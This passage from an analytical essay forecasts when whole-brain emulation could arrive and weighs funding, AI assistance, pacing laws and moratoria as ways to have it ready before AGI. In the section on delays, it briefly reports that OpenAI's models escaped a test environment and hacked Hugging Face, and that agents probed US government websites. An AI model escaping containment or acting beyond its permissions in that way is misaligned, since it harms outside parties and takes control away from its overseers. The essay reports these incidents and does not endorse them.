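2. It picks a budget for computing of between $1 million and $1 billion.
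3. It projects the price of computing power with an S-curve fitted to past data, and finds the year when the budget buys enough.
4. It picks a year within the next three decades in which serious work on scanning begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten.
5. Neuroscience starts in the same year but takes a much less predictable time, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives only when the last of the three technologies it needs is ready, so it comes later than a forecast for any one of them would suggest. If the three were independent and each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be one in eight. In Sandberg's model the chance is somewhat better, because scanning and neuroscience begin at the same time.

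In the 80% of runs in which computers became powerful enough, the median arrival date for emulation was 2064. A quarter of the dates were before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% were before 2040. Counting all runs, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%.

Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The order affects what emulations could do for AI safety. When hardware comes last, a million dollars buys at most one emulation at first. When neuroscience comes last, computers may have been powerful enough for decades, so people could run huge numbers of emulations or run them very fast. Eth's plan needs something like this, because it relies on emulations doing a lot of safety work quickly. But a late breakthrough in neuroscience could also come with little warning, whereas people waiting for hardware would have time to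 see emulations of smaller animals first.

Sandberg describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, and some of its results depend heavily on the data. With an older set of computer prices, the median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the share of runs that never produced an emulation rose from 20% to 51%. The model also puts no limit on how much scanning can cost and does not include recording brain activity.

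Hardware may now be less of an obstacle than it was in most of the model's runs. Running one emulation would cost about $350 million a year, according to the 2026 memo on emulation and AI risk, and that is within the model's budget. If this estimate is for a sufficiently detailed emulation, the arrival date depends mostly on scanning and neuroscience, where Sandberg had the least data.

### Two more optimistic forecasts

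Schons estimates that with about $100 million, researchers might produce an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that works, the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

All the uncertainty Schons describes points toward later dates and higher costs. The mouse could easily take ten more years and ten times as much money, and the human brain 20 to 50 more years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Most of Sandberg's dates fall in or before that range, but the two forecasts are not fully independent, since Schons consulted Sandberg.

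Schons arrives at the late 2040s, about a century before electrodes would record a whole human brain, by assuming that researchers will not need such a recording. They would instead learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity, then infer the activity of human neurons from a scan of a dead brain. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The approach would also combine data from many people, so the first human emulation would probably not have any particular person's memories or character. Eth's argument relies on choosing someone unusually ethical to emulate, which would be impossible with a generic brain.

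David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, has proposed a plan that might produce human emulations before 2040 if it had unlimited funding. He discussed it with Sandberg and others in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), where one participant estimates that it would take 15 years and about $500 billion in total.

Imaging is the largest cost they worked out in detail. Expansion microscopy would swell the brain from 1.4 liters to about 1.9 cubic meters. One light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin layer of tissue at a time, can image 10,000 cubic micrometers a second. Finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. The project would need nearly 400 times as much microscope time as the memo estimates, mainly because the memo assumes much faster microscopes.

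Mass production should lower the price. One participant calculated that if the cost fell by 20% with each doubling of production, the last microscopes would cost 1.4% as much as the first. But this counts 19 doublings from the first unit, whereas $200,000 is the price after manufacturers have already made many. If they have made 3,000 similar microscopes, for example, reaching 600,000 more takes fewer than eight doublings. The new microscopes would then cost about 26% of the present price on average, or about $31 billion in total.

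X-rays from a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator, could be much cheaper. Dalrymple estimated that 300 imaging stations at $10 million each could scan the brain in ten years for $3 billion, if engineers made them ten times as fast. However, X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of protein. Dalrymple thinks there is about a 70% chance that the proteins in neurons' outer membranes will be an obstacle, because they determine how each neuron responds to signals. X-rays would be enough only if researchers could predict these proteins from the neurons' shapes. To find out whether they can, researchers would first have to measure the proteins in sample tissue.

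| Forecast | Human emulation | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's plan | Before 2040 | Unlimited funding |
| Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Success with small animals first |
| Sandberg | Median 2064, middle half 2053 to 2080 | Computers become powerful enough |

Even the earliest of these dates is about a decade later than the dates in the AI forecasts described earlier. If those forecasts are right, emulation will be too late for AGI unless someone greatly speeds it up or delays AI.

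### What money would have to do

The formula that links spending to progress (new rate = old rate × M^β) also works in reverse. To achieve a speed-up of S, total spending has to grow by a factor of

M = S^(1/β)

The table applies this to electrodes with ten years left. The last column assumes the extra money has no effect for the first five years.

| Goal | Budget if β is 0.5 | Budget if β is 0.25 | Budget if β is 0.5, with a five-year delay |
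|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neurons in a person | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| One million neurons | 12 times | 140 times | 35 times |
| Human brain | 140 times | 21,000 times | 530 times |

The milestone of 1,000 neurons in a person could plausibly arrive in time with more money. Doubling the budget is an ordinary political decision, and it would be enough even if β were low or the effect took five years to appear.

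If electrode development now receives $100 million a year, an illustrative figure, the last column implies that recording a whole human brain would require $53 billion a year. The formula almost certainly fails at that scale, because there are too few trained people and the tissue can't hold that many probes. A funder with this goal would do better to pay for several new methods, or for research into whether emulation needs such recordings at all.

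### How much help AI would have to give

Amdahl's law sets a minimum on how much of the work AI has to speed up. Even if AI made its share of the work instantaneous, achieving an overall speed-up of S would require that share to be at least

1 − 1/S

AI would have to take over at least 92% of the work to achieve the 12-fold speed-up, 71% to reach a million neurons within ten years, and 17% to reach 1,000 neurons in a person. Better spike sorting might account for the 17%. Reaching 92% would require automating surgery and most animal experiments, and finding a way to avoid waiting months to see whether an implant damages the brain.

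Dalrymple ranked the steps in brain emulation by how soon AI could speed them up. Tracing neurons in images came first, and AI has been helping with that since about 2017. Next came modeling how a nervous system behaves, then choosing where to point the microscopes, and then designing the microscopes. Managing the manufacture and repair of hundreds of thousands of microscopes came last. Dalrymple expects AI to be close to superintelligence by the time it can do that, so its help with this step would come too late to prepare for superintelligence.

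AI assistance also has a drawback that funding mostly doesn't, because the same AI speeds up AI research. If AI progress doubles in speed, a capability that was ten years away is only five years away, and recording a human brain in time requires a 24-fold speed-up instead of a 12-fold one. AI would therefore have to double the speed of neural recording just to keep the chances of finishing in time the same. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 suggests that AI progress is already speeding up this much.

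Tools that consist mostly of software have a better chance of arriving in time. AI can speed up formal proof, for example, about as much as it speeds up programming, so the required speed-up need not grow. This is a reason for people who want AI to help with safety to choose plans that depend on such tools.

### How much delay would help

Slowing AI down gives a safety tool more time to arrive, even if the tool improves no faster. In late November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that under the proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

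Anthropic has adopted its own shorter wait of 14 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also postponed its next model until January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial."

OpenAI says it partially paused training for two weeks after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the company Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In September, it halted training of its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and it expected to pause again as new problems emerged (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). By OpenAI's account, the September pause ended on October 1, after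 11 days. Training resumed under stricter controls (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

The table shows how much electrode recording improves during each of these delays.

| Delay | Length | Improvement in electrode recording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | 0.5% |
| Postponement of Anthropic's next model | Six weeks | 1.5% |
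| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 2.2% to 3.3% |

If the deadline is ten years away and the rate of improvement doesn't change, recording 1,000 neurons in a person needs about two more years, a million neurons about 25 more, and a human brain 110 more.

Repeated waits could add up to the two years. If the law imposed a 90-day wait on each new generation of models, the waits would total 2.2 years after nine generations. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Such waits could not plausibly add up to 110 years.

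These measures are instead meant to give developers time to test a model and fix problems before it helps build its successor. Ninety days can matter a lot for that purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team now favors work that could produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. A tool that doubled in performance every six months would improve by about 41% in 90 days.

A delay long enough for neural recording would have to be a general pause, which Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Many supporters of a slowdown want much less than a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a signatory of July's open letter on pacing AI development, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate."

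### Racing the end of a moratorium

The memo on emulation considers a scenario in which governments recognize the danger when AGI arrives and agree to ban further development, and researchers use AGI to build emulations during the ban. The ban might collapse before they finish, so money spent on emulation today could help by shortening the work left to do during the ban.

Suppose the moratorium has the same chance of collapsing each month, h. The probability that it survives for T months is e^(−hT). If emulations take T months to build and earlier spending brings them forward by Δ months, the chance of finishing in time rises by

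e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT)

For a small Δ, this is approximately

hΔ e^(−hT)

The increase is small if the moratorium is very fragile, because it will probably collapse before the emulations are ready either way. It is also small if the moratorium is very stable, because the emulations will be in time either way. To find the value of h in between that gives the largest increase, set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

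Δ e^(−hT) (1 − hT) = 0

The solution is h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the emulations take to build. Putting this back into the approximation gives a maximum increase of

Δ / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. The result depends only on the fraction by which the spending shortens the work. Shortening it by 10% raises the chance of success by at most about 4 percentage points.

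The memo assumes that emulations take 12 months to build and that $100 million spent before AGI brings them forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. The maximum increase is therefore 0.9%. If the moratorium lasted an average of either three months or ten years, the increase would be about 0.2%. The memo uses 0.3% as a reasonable middle value.

It then multiplies this by a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree on such a moratorium. Finally, it assumes that getting emulations in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The product is a three-in-a-million reduction in risk for $100 million.

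If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, three in a million still corresponds to about 25,000 lives, or $4,000 each. The memo's objection is that a larger program would add little. It estimates that $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, and that $1 billion would save less than twice as much as $100 million. By its standard, $10 million could be worth spending, but $1 billion clearly is not.

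The nine-day figure is the most doubtful number in this calculation. Spending on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so $100 million would pay for several years of work at the current pace. The memo predicts that most of that work will become obsolete because AGI could redo it quickly. It also assumes that the slowest step after AGI will be learning how neurons change over time, and that researchers can do little of this beforehand.

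But the memo also estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million. If a million were enough, having them ready could remove the months spent growing neurons after AGI. The approximation is less accurate for a saving as large as three months, but the exact formula gives a maximum increase of about 10.5%. The final result would be more than ten times the memo's, or more than 100 times if the chance of a useful moratorium were 10% instead of 1%.

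No evidence rules out either change, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. It could also be too high. If emulations took five years to build and the money still saved only nine days, the maximum increase would fall below 0.2%.

### When safety research speeds up AI

All of these calculations assume that work on a tool does not change the deadline. Brain research could bring the deadline forward by speeding up AI, in which case funding it is useful only if it brings the tool forward by more.

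The main worry is a project that stops partway. Long before researchers could emulate a person, they might have an accurate model of how one kind of neuron changes with experience. They would be tempted to fill the remaining gaps with machine learning, which could make a partial emulation more capable without making it more human. AI developers could copy the useful parts at any stage, and those parts would be hard to keep secret in a large project.

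One reply is that AI has borrowed very little from neuroscience so far. The memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two: the idea of a neural network (1958) and a design for processing images (1989). It finds a weak influence in five others and none in the remaining 13, which include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But neuroscientists know little about how the brain learns, so this record may not be a good guide to how much AI would borrow from a project that came close to succeeding.

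The memo makes a second estimate to try to allow for that. It assumes a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea, which moves AI forward by five years. Neuroscience would then speed up AI by an average of one year per decade, or 10%. If $100 million is 7% of a year's relevant research, it would bring AGI forward by two and a half days. By the memo's estimate, the same money would bring emulation forward by nine days, but both figures are too rough for the difference to mean much.

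A stronger reply is that kinds of brain research differ in how much they help AI developers. A connectome mostly shows the connections a brain has already formed, and only indirectly how it learned them. It could be especially useful for studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, which probably contain many of the specialized circuits behind social instincts such as compassion. Understanding those circuits might help people build AI that cares about others, while understanding how the cortex learns would mainly help them build more capable AI. The measurements of how neurons change, which looked valuable in the moratorium calculation, are closer to the second kind of research. The research that would save the most time after AGI may therefore also be the most likely to bring AGI closer.

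Tools unrelated to the brain can have the same side effect. Developers train reasoning models on checkable problems, and a proof checker can provide an almost unlimited supply of them, so better formal proof could make AI more capable at programming and mathematics. Interpretability might help developers find wasteful parts of a model. Nobody has measured either effect, but both tools are already useful for current AI systems, so their benefits do not depend on reaching a distant threshold.
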